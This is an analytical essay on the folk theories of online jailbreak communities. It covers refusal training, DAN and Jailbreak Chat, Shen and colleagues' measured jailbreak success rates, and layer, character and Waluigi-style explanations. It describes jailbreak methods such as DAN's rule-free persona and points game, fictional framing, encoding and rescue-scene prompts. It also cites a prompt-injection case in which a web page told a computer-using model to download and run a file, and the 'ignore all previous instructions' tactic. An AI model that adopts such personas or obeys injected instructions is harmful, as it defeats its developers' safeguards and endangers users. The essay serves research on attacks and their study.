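# The folk theories of online jailbreak communities and what they got right

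## How chatbots are trained to refuse, and what counts as a folk theory

A jailbreak is an input written to make a chatbot answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, hobbyists have traded jailbreaks, and explanations of why they work, on Reddit, Discord, X and prompt-sharing sites. Most of these people could see only what they typed and what the chatbot replied. Researchers who study how people use technology call explanations formed this way folk theories. Judging the jailbreakers' theories requires knowing how a chatbot is trained to refuse and what it would mean for such a theory to be right.

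### From predicting text to declining requests

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The first and longest stage of its training teaches it to predict text. The developer feeds it an enormous body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. In symbols, it lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the actual next token and p is the probability the model gave it. The penalty for a single token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability was 0.01.

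A model at this stage does not consistently refuse requests or even answer questions. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because its training text contains both patterns.

Developers then train the model into an assistant. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the two usual methods. In supervised instruction tuning, the model trains on instructions paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's preferences between replies become a reward signal that trains the model to produce the kinds of replies they preferred. Safety training is the part of this stage in which the model learns to refuse some requests. The examples and ratings favour declining a request for help with a burglary, for instance. Lin stresses that both methods change the same weights that encode the model's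 knowledge and skills, but this alone does not settle how far refusing can be separated from the model's other behaviour.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and used another model, GPT-5.5, to sort the responses. The models declined 77% of the requests, complied fully with 17% and complied partly with 4%. For the remaining 2%, an error message indicated that a separate filter had blocked the request. Compliance ranged from 8% for one small Llama model to 38% for one version of Qwen. The researchers had picked the requests for their harmfulness and not for any trick in the wording, so the models gave a fair number of answers without anyone trying to jailbreak them.

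About 70% of the refusals appealed to ethics or the law, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the developer's rules and 1% claimed inability. The researchers coded the wording of the refusals, which is a product of training, and not the process that produced them. A user could still easily conclude from the moral wording that the refusals come from someone with scruples who might be persuaded. The wording also changes between generations of models. OpenAI and Anthropic models apologised in more than 90% of their refusals in early 2024, but in 0 to 4% by early 2026.

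### What the model reads, and how a reply gets picked

The context is all the text the model reads before it writes its next word, including its own earlier replies. If a user mentions at the start of a chat that her name is Ana, the model can use the name twenty messages later because that line is still in the context. The model's weights do not change during ordinary use.

The context usually includes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator (the business running the chatbot) places before the conversation. A bank might use one to limit its assistant to questions about accounts and cards.

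The model uses the context to compute a probability for each possible next token, and the software then draws one token according to those probabilities. This step, called sampling, is why the same prompt can get different replies. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. With two options at 90% and 10%, a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 cuts the less likely option to about 1.2%.

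Because a chatbot's answers are sampled, it is easy to credit a change in the prompt for a result that was due to chance. Suppose a model refuses a certain request nine times in ten. Someone who sends it ten times has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one answer, and if they change a word before every attempt, the last change before the answer will seem to have caused it. *It's like a rubber duck that talks back* (2024), a study of people analysing data with Microsoft's Bing Chat, describes the same problem outside jailbreaking. Participants revised their prompts on a hunch, and if the result improved, which could well happen by chance, the hunch seemed confirmed. The study warns that unreliable folk theories of prompting may develop this way over time.

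### Filters outside the model, numbers inside it

A company may also add classifiers, separate programs that read prompts or replies and block some of them. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Its censorship of subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests is partly built into the weights. In DeepSeek's official app, filters on the company's servers also monitor the conversation and can interrupt or overwrite replies. Someone who downloads the model avoids these filters but still gets the censorship built into the weights. Stacking safeguards like this is now a common strategy, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), from a group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls "defence-in-depth".

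To a user, a trained refusal and a blocked message can look much alike. Telling them apart sometimes requires looking at the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. The model computes a long list of these numbers for every token, and the list for the word "bank" differs between a sentence about a river and a sentence about a loan.

A direction is a pattern in a model's activations that tracks one property. To look for a French direction, a researcher can average the activations over many French sentences, do the same for English ones, and subtract the English average from the French one. If the result, d, captures the difference, then for a new sentence with activations h, h · d will be high if the sentence is in French and low if it is in English. Researchers can find a candidate refusal direction in the same way, by subtracting the average for requests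 the model answers from the average for requests it refuses.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, so the programmer Simon Willison (2024), who coined the second term, wrote a post to distinguish them. He defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety measures built into a model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application built on top of a model. Such an application combines its developer's trusted instructions with text from elsewhere, and an attacker who controls that text can insert their own instructions. Willison took the name from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

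Later in 2024 Willison shared a simple example from the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who had tested an Anthropic demonstration in which the model Claude operates a desktop computer. Rehberger put a line on a web page asking the computer to download a file and launch it. The user in such an attack is the victim and has asked for nothing forbidden. The folk theories discussed here are about jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

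### Folk theories, from thermostats to chatbots

In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, the anthropologist Willett Kempton (1986) called folk theories "folk" because a group shares them and picks them up from everyday experience or from other people. He called them theories because they use abstractions that apply to many similar situations, allow predictions and guide what people do. He contrasted them with the institutional theories that specialists learn from scientific literature and controlled experiments.

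In the 2010s researchers borrowed the concept to study how people make sense of algorithms they cannot inspect, such as Facebook's news feed. *The Algorithm and the User* (DeVito, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) found four definitions in use, which all treat folk theories as informal knowledge but differ on points such as whether a folk theory has to explain causes. What researchers counted as folk theories varied just as much, from rules of thumb about which posts get seen to a vague sense of the algorithm as a mysterious interloper. A workable definition for jailbreaking combines the idea of informal knowledge with Kempton's emphasis on action: a folk theory is an informal explanation that users build of how an opaque system works, and act on.

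Lin points out that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the sophistication of the person giving it, and that researchers can hold folk theories alongside technical ones. The phrase "stochastic parrots" began as shorthand in an academic critique of large language models. On Lin's account, it became a folk theory when people began using it without that argument, as a general description of what the systems are.

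Most people know what chatbots are for. In *How do people think AI works?*, the education researcher Punya Mishra (2026) reanalysed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults and found that 86% correctly identified writing and answering questions as what chatbots do, although 42% had never used one. But people interviewed in the United States and India for *Where Information Comes From*, a report from the news and technology research centre CNTI, lacked a clear vocabulary for how a chatbot produces language and used words for human processes, such as "thinking", instead.

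*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) analysed focus group discussions in which laypeople tried to explain how chatbots like ChatGPT work. The participants' folk theories covered where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, how it works, what characteristics it seems to have, and what users expect of it. People built these theories by interpreting terms they had heard, such as "machine learning", by drawing conclusions from their own use of chatbots, and by comparing chatbots to familiar objects. The theories then shaped their strategies for using chatbots. Focus groups can show what people believe and how they reason their way to it, but they cannot establish how common a belief is. The study did not set out to test whether the participants were correct.

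*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), an earlier interview study, sorted users' pictures of ChatGPT into three types. Four participants treated it more or less as magic, where a message goes in and an answer comes out. Eight thought of it as a "super searcher" that looks things up and assembles a reply. Six understood that a single trained model generates the text. Each picture suggests a different way to phrase a request and a different guess about why an answer was bad. Jailbreakers also work from such pictures, but more persistently. They try a wording, watch the reply, and adjust both the wording and the theory.

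### What it takes for a folk theory to be right

Kempton's study of home thermostats gives a good reason not to treat "it works" and "it's true" as the same claim. A thermostat is a switch that turns the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room is warm enough. The furnace burns at a constant rate. Many people instead think of the thermostat as a valve, like a gas pedal, and believe a higher setting makes the furnace heat faster. Of the 12 Michigan residents Kempton questioned closely, two held this valve theory in full and at least three more held part of it. From those interviews and two other small studies, he estimated that between a quarter and half of Americans used at least some of it.

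The valve theory is false, but some of its advice is good. It implies that a lower setting burns less fuel, so people who believe it have a reason to turn the dial down at night. Doing so does save fuel, but because a cooler house loses less heat through its outer shell. One woman told Kempton that her husband, who more accurately pictured the furnace switching on and off, insisted that turning the heat down saved nothing because the furnace would have to warm everything up again.

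A folk theory of jailbreaking can be right in three ways, and it can be right in one but wrong in another. One way is that the practice works, meaning that people who follow it get refused content more often than people who make the same request without it. A single success is poor evidence of that, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary and because the models tested by Li, Wang and colleagues went along with about a fifth of harmful requests even without a jailbreak. Showing that a practice works requires comparing success rates with and without it. The success rate is the share of attempts that get the refused content, as judged by a stated method.

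The explanation can also predict new cases. A good hobbyist account of why a wording works should imply which untried wordings will work and which will fail, on which requests and which models. If people revise the account after every result to fit what happened, it has predicted nothing, however many successes it can explain.

A folk theory can also be right about the cause, which is the hardest to show. The valve theory of the thermostat works well in practice, but only some of its predictions hold. It is right about the fuel bill and wrong that the furnace burns harder at a higher setting. It is also wrong about the cause, which is easiest to see by opening the thermostat and finding a switch. With a language model, the nearest equivalent is to measure the activations, change them along a direction, and check whether refusals appear or disappear as the theory predicts. Researchers can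 do this only with models whose weights they have. Much of the hobbyists' effort went into closed products such as ChatGPT, where, as Lin notes, outsiders cannot tell where the model's own behaviour ends and external filtering begins.

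## The communities that shared jailbreaks

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and people soon began posting screenshots of jailbreaks on Reddit and Twitter (renamed X in 2023). Taking part required no programming. Both the attacks and the replies were in ordinary English, so anyone who saw a screenshot could judge the result and try the same thing. A few enthusiasts collected examples in public lists and Twitter accounts. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports that the companies building the models also used these collections.

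Community members shared screenshots of successful jailbreaks, but the screenshots didn't show how many refusals had come first, so members had no good way to tell a reliable method from one that had worked by chance.

The most famous early jailbreak was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", in which users asked ChatGPT to play a second AI that had broken free of OpenAI's rules. A Reddit user called walkerspider posted a DAN prompt in December 2022, and others rewrote it and numbered their versions in order, though later versions were not necessarily better. DAN 5.0, from February 2023, added a scoring game in which the character lost points for refusing.

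In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced close copies of DAN from site to site. The earliest copy in their data dates from 8 January 2023, on a Reddit forum for sharing prompts. About a month later, variants appeared on other Reddit forums and on Discord, a chat service whose servers people join through invite links. The copies stopped spreading after October 2023.

### The people Inie and colleagues interviewed

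Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people by video call in December 2022 and January 2023, just as DAN was starting to spread. They first approached the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaking on Twitter, Discord and Slack, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. They recorded nearly 27 hours of interviews. From the second interview on, they asked people to share their screens and attack a model while explaining what they were doing.

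The researchers used grounded theory, starting without a hypothesis and building categories by labelling passages in the interviews. Early on, they invited an interviewee to help with the labelling, so the analysis is partly the work of an insider.

The activity had no settled name yet. Six interviewees called it prompt engineering, four called it red teaming (attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses), four called it prompt injection, and only two called it jailbreaking. Others offered alchemy, scrying and spellcasting. The researchers chose "LLM red teaming", where LLM stands for large language model, and defined it by five traits:

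- It is limit-seeking: people try to get a model to do what its creators did not want.
- It is non-malicious: they do not intend to cause harm.
- It is manual: they write the prompts themselves instead of generating them with a program.
- It is a team effort: they borrow and modify each other's prompts, even without belonging to a formal team.
- It requires an "alchemist mindset": they mix ingredients and see what happens, often without knowing why something works.

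Two of these traits result in large part from how the researchers designed the study. They focused on hand-written prompts, so the activity they describe is manual. They also recruited people who posted openly under some public identity, and they acknowledge that an interviewee was unlikely to confess to a crime. The interviews are good evidence that harmless jailbreaking existed and had its own culture, but we cannot infer from them what share of all jailbreaking was harmless.

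The sample also leaned heavily towards professionals. Eight of the 28 had PhDs. The job titles included research scientist, software engineer, game designer and penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems with the owner's permission), and the employers included Microsoft, Google and the University of California, Berkeley. Some interviewees worked on company red teams. There were also artists, students and someone who did inventory at a weed farm, but the sample was unlikely to include anonymous teenagers from Reddit. Few women took part. The researchers approached 12 people who were not men, and four agreed to an interview.

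Most interviewees attacked models in their spare time, out of curiosity or for fun. One wanted a fight scene between Tom Bombadil and Drax, settled for a story in which the two discussed their feelings, and found it funnier than a fight. Others worried about where the technology was going. One wanted to show that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not have his models under control. Attention on social media was another reward, and one person hoped to be hired to do this.

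According to one interviewee, the whole scene was "maybe at most like a dozen people on Twitter" who traded ideas in group chats, much as performers do in improvised comedy. Professional red teamers had their own Slack group but also took ideas from Twitter. People were careful to credit each other's prompts. Only one interviewee recalled any criticism for publishing jailbreaks, and it came from someone who thought the publicity had made them fashionable.

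An attack typically took between 15 minutes and an afternoon. Most interviewees kept no organised record of their prompts or the replies, though many felt they should. One described "notes and notes and notes" and a jumbled mess. Without a count of failures, most interviewees could not have worked out a success rate even for their own prompts.

### From Jailbreak Chat to FlowGPT

In early 2023 Alex Albert, then a computer science student, ran Jailbreak Chat, a website that collected jailbreaks. Fortune (2023) reported that visitors could add their own, try other people's and vote them up or down according to how well they worked. Albert also started a newsletter, *The Prompt Report*, which he said had several thousand followers by April. By then the people trading jailbreaks included many anonymous Reddit users as well as tech workers and university professors.

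Voting improved on screenshots because a prompt that failed for everybody would presumably fall in the rankings. But an upvote does not show what the voter asked for or how many attempts it took. The site stopped updating after May 2023.

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts from Jailbreak Chat and 13 other sources, covering December 2022 to December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. The researchers identified them mainly from users' labels. Three people then checked a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly with one another.

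| Where the prompts came from | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|
| Reddit (three forums) | 425 |
| Discord (six servers) | 469 |
| Websites (FlowGPT, Jailbreak Chat, AIPRM) | 509 |
| Existing public datasets | 2 |

The six Discord servers were ChatGPT, ChatGPT Prompt Engineering, Spreadsheet Warriors, AI Prompt Sharing, LLM Promptwriting and BreakGPT. The researchers found them by searching a public directory of servers for "ChatGPT" and checking the 20 largest results for channels that collected prompts. This search would have missed small private servers and any others not listed in the directory. Some Discord users asked others not to repost certain prompts on public sites, where the prompts might attract attention. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit.

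Of the 803 accounts that shared at least one jailbreak, 632 did so only once. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that most contributors were amateurs. But 28 accounts kept sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, with an average of nine prompts each. The most prolific account refined and shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days. It quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. An account doesn't always correspond to one person, so these counts only approximate the number of contributors.

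Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62% and 100% of each month's new jailbreaks. From September, websites supplied more than 75%. Most of the website prompts came from FlowGPT, a general prompt-sharing site where users could tag a prompt as a jailbreak. Shen and colleagues suggest that people had begun packaging jailbreaks with models, ready for others to use, and that Reddit and Discord served more to advertise these packages. People who use a ready-made package have less reason to wonder why it works than people who reword prompts themselves.

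### What the "131 communities" are

Shen and colleagues also report "131 jailbreak communities", which are clusters of similar prompts, not groups of people. They compared every pair of jailbreaks by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. They linked two prompts if their similarity was above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, then used a standard algorithm to find sets of prompts with many links between them. The term "communities" comes from network research, where this procedure is called "community detection" whatever the items are.

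*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) refers to 131 jailbreak communities "over platforms such as Reddit and Discord". These communities are clusters of prompts, though the wording could easily be read as meaning 131 forums. One person could have prompts in several clusters, and one cluster could contain prompts from dozens of accounts.

About 91% of the clusters had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters involved two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the 11 largest involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. The researchers read these 11 and named each one. "Basic" contained DAN and its close relatives, "Advanced" combined several tricks at once, and "Virtualization" put the request inside a fictional world.

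Shen and colleagues suggest that some prompts spread because users passed on the ones that worked, but their own tests support this only weakly. On GPT-3.5, prompts from the 11 big clusters succeeded 68.5% of the time on average, compared with 64.4% for a sample of 129 prompts from the small clusters. Sixteen of those 129 prompts, including eight from Discord, succeeded more than 95% of the time, so plenty of effective jailbreaks evidently never became popular.

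Users also kept making jailbreaks longer. The average was 555 tokens, one and a half times as long as an ordinary shared prompt, and jailbreaks were longest in months when ChatGPT was updated. Yet the researchers found no statistically significant relation between a prompt's length and its success.

### How well the prompts worked in 2023

To measure success rates, Shen and colleagues picked five prompts from each of the 11 big clusters. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and sent every question with every prompt five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts per model. An attempt counted as a success only if the reply answered the question, not if it just described the topic in general terms. They also sent the questions without a jailbreak for comparison, which screenshots and votes did not provide.

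| Model (2023 version) | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu AI) | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |

The researchers could identify the prompts with near-perfect scores in the last column only after testing them all. A hobbyist who copied one of the tested prompts at random would have had results closer to the average. The average jailbreak barely helped on PaLM 2, which makes sense because people had mostly written the prompts for ChatGPT.

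The high rates without a jailbreak come largely from subjects that OpenAI's policy prohibited but that the models usually answered questions about anyway. GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the questions about political lobbying without a jailbreak and 90% with one. In one case, the jailbreak had the model play a character whose job was to please men, and in that role it declined to write campaign emails because that was not its purpose. GPT-3.5 usually refused to help with illegal activity, but jailbreaks raised the success rate on those questions from 5% to 52% on average, and to 100% with the most effective prompt.

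The communities had found jailbreaks that worked, at least on the models of 2023. Separate classifiers did little to stop them. Researchers tested three with GPT-3.5. OpenAI's classifier reduced the average success rate by nine percentage points, and the others reduced it by three and two points.

Then OpenAI released a new version of GPT-3.5 on 6 November 2023. The same prompts from the big clusters had succeeded 68.5% of the time on the March version and 67.1% on the June version, but they succeeded only 10.3% of the time on the new one. The most effective prompt fell from almost 100% to 48%. Without a jailbreak, the model answered 41.6% of the questions, about the same as before. These prompts had helped users for most of that year, but after the update the average one made the model much less likely to answer.

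Shen and colleagues then attached the failed jailbreaks to harmless questions, such as a simple sum, and the model still refused. They inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the jailbreak prompts. Lightly rewording the prompts restored some of their success, which suggests that the safeguard depended partly on wording. Hobbyists often said that a jailbreak had been "patched", and in this case they seem to have been right.

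### Ordinary users, enthusiasts and criminals

The 803 accounts belonged to people who published jailbreaks, but many more people only try to get around a refusal. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 British adults in June and July 2024, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% used a chatbot at least weekly, and 906 of these completed the main survey properly.

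Of the 834 people with a recorded answer about refusals, 351 said a chatbot had refused them at least once. About two-thirds of them (231) had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had deliberately refused to give, half of them more than once. This group made up 25% of the full sample, or 28% of those with a recorded answer.

Grosse and Ebert deliberately define jailbreaking broadly, so someone who politely rephrased a question after a refusal would count, as would someone who pasted in a DAN prompt. They asked respondents whether and why they had tried it, but not how, so the 28% cannot be read as the share of users who knew about Jailbreak Chat or r/ChatGPTJailbreak. They suggest that "exploring a new technology" might describe most of these attempts better.

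Respondents chose the three listed reasons about equally often: to explore the chatbot's limits (129), to entertain themselves (121) and to get specific information (120). Some chose more than one. One respondent added that they were writing a book with a gory scene, and another thought the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request. Curiosity and fun were also the main motives among the experts in the interview study, but many ordinary users simply wanted specific information.

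Women made up 42% of the weekly users but 26% of those who had tried to get past a refusal. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about chatbots were also more likely to have tried. However, when such characteristics were combined in one statistical model, none reliably predicted who had tried.

Some people had a more political motive. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) discusses social media users who reply to a suspected bot with new instructions, hoping it will follow them and reveal that it is a bot. In a widely shared screenshot, an account spreading misinformation about the war in Ukraine appears to follow such instructions, though nobody has verified the screenshot. Under Willison's distinction, this is closer to prompt injection than to jailbreaking, because the user is attacking an application somebody else set up.

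Criminals use jailbreaks too. Shen and colleagues point to underground services that rely on jailbreak prompts to get harmful material out of public models. The sellers of these services profit from what the model produces and have good reason to keep a working prompt secret, whereas hobbyists get credit for publishing theirs. Sellers can still copy prompts from public forums. The evidence about motives comes from people who talked to researchers, and the evidence about prompts comes mostly from places researchers could find, so both probably miss most malicious users.

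### The Reddit ban

The best-known jailbreaker of the following years was Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous X user who posts jailbreaks of new models soon after their release. Pliny also runs a Discord server called BASI, where others trade techniques. The main gathering place on Reddit was r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues collected their data in 2023 and reportedly grew to over 229,000.

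Reddit banned the forum in December 2025. PiunikaWeb (2025), a small technology news site, reported the ban on 18 December and said members had received no warning. The notice on the page cited Reddit's Rule 8, which usually covers interfering with normal use of the site. Some users guessed that Reddit was protecting its deals to supply data to AI companies, but the notice did not give that reason.

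At about the same time, Pliny noticed a change in X's terms of service, due to take effect on 15 January 2026. The new terms prohibited jailbreaking and prompt injection meant to override safety controls, and X could close the accounts of people who broke them. PiunikaWeb also mentioned that GitHub, a site for sharing code, was removing jailbreak collections, and suggested, based only on the timing, that the platforms might be acting together.

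Former members of the Reddit forum reportedly moved to Discord servers, and some took their prompts to decentralised platforms, which no single company controls. The prompts are harder for newcomers to find and for researchers to study there. Shen and colleagues had saved 225 jailbreaks from r/ChatGPTJailbreak by the end of November 2023. Their collection does not cover the forum's last two years, when most of its members joined.

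## Four explanations of why models comply

Jailbreakers explained their successes in four main ways. The first, the layer view, was that safety is a removable layer over an unrestricted model. The second, the character view, was that the model continues the text as whatever character the text sets up. The third, the persuasion view, was that the model yields to pressure and argument as a person does. The fourth, the trial-and-error view, was that nobody knows why jailbreaks work and only trying things helps.

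People mixed these views freely. One expert whom Inie and colleagues interviewed talked about bypassing the model's "net" and also complained about werewolves that wouldn't leave a story. The researchers sorted what people did into 12 strategies and 35 techniques, but those categories don't show why people thought the techniques worked. Someone who asks for a forbidden answer inside a story may be hiding the request, changing the character the model plays or coaxing the model.

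The interviewees' metaphors are better evidence of their beliefs. They most often described the model as a fortress with walls, guards and back doors. The next most common metaphor was an object in space that could be pushed around or backed into a corner. Others spoke of steering the model, bending it, or invoking it like a god. But a metaphor can also be just a habit of speech, since people who work in computer security say "bypass" whatever they are attacking.

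### Walls, nets and layers

The word "jailbreak" was familiar from phones. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* (2023) compares the practice to jailbreaking an iPhone to run unapproved apps. The phone was always capable of running those apps, and jailbreaking only removes the restriction. The comparison implies that a chatbot already contains the forbidden answers, behind some kind of barrier.

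Jailbreakers often talked this way. The Reddit user SessionGloomy, who wrote DAN 5.0, told Business Insider that he wanted to see whether he could "bypass their filters". Alex Albert, who ran Jailbreak Chat, told Fortune that getting an answer the model would otherwise withhold was like unlocking the next level of a video game.

One of Inie's interviewees started to describe "this ethics layer that they put on top of it" and then corrected himself, saying that the developers had baked it in. Some trick might remove a separate layer all at once, but if the ethics are baked in, a jailbreaker can only look for cases that the training missed.

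The order of training gives the layer view its best support. Safety training comes last, so it could plausibly cover up what the model learned earlier without erasing it. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, similarly told Vice that safety measures added afterwards are "inherently limited", because it is hard to keep a model trained on toxic text from reproducing some of it. Developers could choose the training text more carefully instead, but Jernite said this costs much more.

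The layer view is correct for separate classifiers, since a company can switch one off without changing the model. The disagreement is about refusals that come from the model itself.

On this view, people usually get past the barrier by disguising the request. One interviewee thought that many jailbreaks consisted of putting the request in an innocent-looking context. Another described distracting the model to "slip something through the filter", and some people wrote requests in code or in an encoding. SessionGloomy had noticed something similar with DAN. Tangermann's *Devious Hack Unlocks Deranged Alter Ego of ChatGPT* quotes his post: "Sometimes, if you make things too obvious, ChatGPT snaps awake."

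If the layer recognises requests by how they look, a better disguise should work better, as long as the model can still understand the request. An undisguised request should fail whatever text surrounds it. The answers should also be about as good as the model could have given without safety training, because the model beneath the layer is unchanged.

One interviewee used similar reasoning to guess which jailbreaks would last. He expected developers to block direct orders to ignore the rules fairly quickly, but to have more trouble with prompts where it is unclear whether a response is appropriate. Another interviewee's gladiator scene is an example. A story about gladiators will probably include killing, and a developer who blocks that also blocks a lot of ordinary historical fiction.

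### The self behind the filter

Some users went further and suspected that the barrier was holding back a truer self. DAN's replies encouraged this suspicion. Know Your Meme records one in which the character complains that it has been parroting politically correct lines and vows to say what it wants from now on. The *Waluigi Effect* wiki page on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, describes purported screenshots of a story that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, wrote about itself. In the story, Sydney lives under a set of rules but "wanted to be free".

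These replies are poor evidence that a hidden self is trapped inside the model. The DAN prompt had already described an AI that broke free of its rules, and the Bing user had asked for a story. In both cases the model could have produced the same text without a hidden self, by continuing what the user had started.

In a February 2023 Twitter post preserved by Know Your Meme, the pseudonymous writer janus drew a related distinction between DAN and the model as it was before safety training. People were talking about DAN "like he's a built in superpowered shadow of chatGPT", which janus thought made some sense because ChatGPT's restrictions naturally bring such a character to mind. But DAN was a story about defying restrictions, while the earlier model could also "do anything" and had no grudge against OpenAI.

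SessionGloomy found that DAN made things up about basic topics more often than the ordinary chatbot did, whereas a freed ChatGPT should know everything that ChatGPT knows and be willing to tell more of it. DAN would argue that the Earth was purple, and it announced that aliens had landed on the White House lawn. Another user asked how to breathe and was told that breathing is unethical. Pero reports in *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building* that a later version of DAN could play a Russian hacker and write what looked like malware, but the code was nonsense.

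That seems more like a model playing a role than one freed from its restrictions. But the DAN prompts also told the model to make up information it didn't have, so a ChatGPT without its safety layer might have produced the same nonsense by following instructions.

### The model as a storyteller

The interviewee with the werewolf problem said that "once the AI decides that there's going to be werewolves in the story", you can't get back to what you were trying to do, and the only remedy is to "undo until there are no more werewolves". His explanation fits how a chatbot generates text, because mentions of werewolves stay in the context and make more werewolves likely.

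On the character view, the polite assistant is one of many characters the model can write, and it refuses certain requests because such a character would. A new character or setting brings new rules. Earlier text in the chat also affects what the model writes next, so one refusal makes another more likely. That would explain why some interviewees abandoned a chat that had gone wrong and started a new one. Someone trying to persuade a person would have more reason to stay and argue.

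Another interviewee applied the idea to a language model that checked incoming prompts while playing the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In his example, an attacker added to the story that the character had died of a heart attack, and the model stopped checking prompts. The interviewee said that the security check was, for the model, "nothing more than a narrative that it continued".

The view also applies to prompts that don't ask for forbidden content. One interviewee wrote his prompts like a professor setting an assignment, with correct spelling and capitals, because he thought this got more accurate replies. He said that on the internet "bad questions tend to elicit bad answers", and that the model had learned this pattern.

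The best-known written version is janus's essay *Simulators*, from September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. It argues that GPT-3, a text-predicting model of the time, produces characters with goals and opinions without sharing them, just as the laws of physics govern an animal that wants food without wanting food themselves. Earlier writers had debated whether advanced AI would be an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that follows orders or an oracle that answers questions. In janus's view, GPT-3 was none of these.

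In *Janus' Simulators*, the blogger Scott Alexander retells a story about a user who asked a model a question and got a stupid answer. The user then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a much better reply, so the plain question had not drawn out the model's best answer. Alexander concludes that "GPT can only simulate". Developers can punish it for simulating bad characters until it only ever simulates a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. On this account, a model complies with a jailbreak because the prompt gets it to simulate a different character.

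Some readers objected that a program can learn to predict text about a process without simulating the process. A defender answered that they had misread the essay, and that the simulation is the text itself, which the model extends one step at a time. The character view depends only on this weaker claim.

### Luigi and Waluigi

Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, tried to explain why rebellious personas like DAN were so easy to find. Nardo claims that training a model to have some property makes it easier to bring out the exact opposite. The effect is named after Waluigi, the nasty counterpart of the good-natured Luigi in Nintendo games.

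Nardo's example is a chatbot called Bob, whose prompt has him say that croissants are terrible. A reader who met Bob on the first page of a novel might suspect that he secretly loves croissants and will lead an uprising by the last chapter. Nardo argued that a model trained on human writing would predict similar twists. Rules tend to appear where people break them, so a forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that somebody has been discussing them. Describing a character also takes a lot of information, but reversing one that has already been described takes very little. And stories often give their heroes an enemy with the opposite traits, such as Cruella de Vil in *101 Dalmatians*.

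Nardo treated the model as keeping several possible characters in play and revising their probabilities as the text goes on, roughly by Bayes' rule:

P(character | text) ∝ P(text | character) × P(character)

A Bob who sincerely dislikes croissants would never praise them, but a Bob who is only pretending to dislike them might criticise them for a long time and then confess. Each criticism is therefore only slight evidence against the pretender, while one word of praise permanently rules out the sincere Bob. Nardo inferred that in a long enough conversation the model will end up playing the pretender, and cited published Bing chats in which the chatbot turned rude and never became polite again.

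Commenters found a mistake in the maths. Suppose a good character is always polite, a bad one is polite half the time, and the two start equally likely. After n polite replies, the probability of the bad character is 1/(2ⁿ + 1), which is one in three after a single reply and one in 1,025 after ten. The chance of ever seeing a rude reply is at most 50%, however long the chat.

Another commenter partly defended the claim by pointing out that a model's context is limited. If the context held only the last ten replies, the probability of the bad character would never fall below one in 1,025. The chance of rudeness would stay at about one in 2,050 per reply, so a long enough chat would eventually produce a rude reply. Nardo accepted the correction and no longer called the change inevitable. One commenter had never seen the change happen and suspected that people had cherry-picked the short examples.

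Nardo thought many jailbreakers wrote "feeble jailbreaks" because they mistakenly imagined a well-behaved character whom they had to hypnotise, coerce or trick. Nardo advised them to treat the chatbot as stories treat a rebel, for instance by playing an ally who has come to set him free. In March 2023 Nardo wrote a jailbreak on this principle, got content that OpenAI filtered heavily, and called the technique's effectiveness good evidence for the theory. The evidence is weak, because Nardo didn't report how often the jailbreak failed or compare it with one built on another theory. A rescue scene also disguises the request and appeals for trust, so people who held the layer view or the persuasion view could cite the same success as evidence for their own views.

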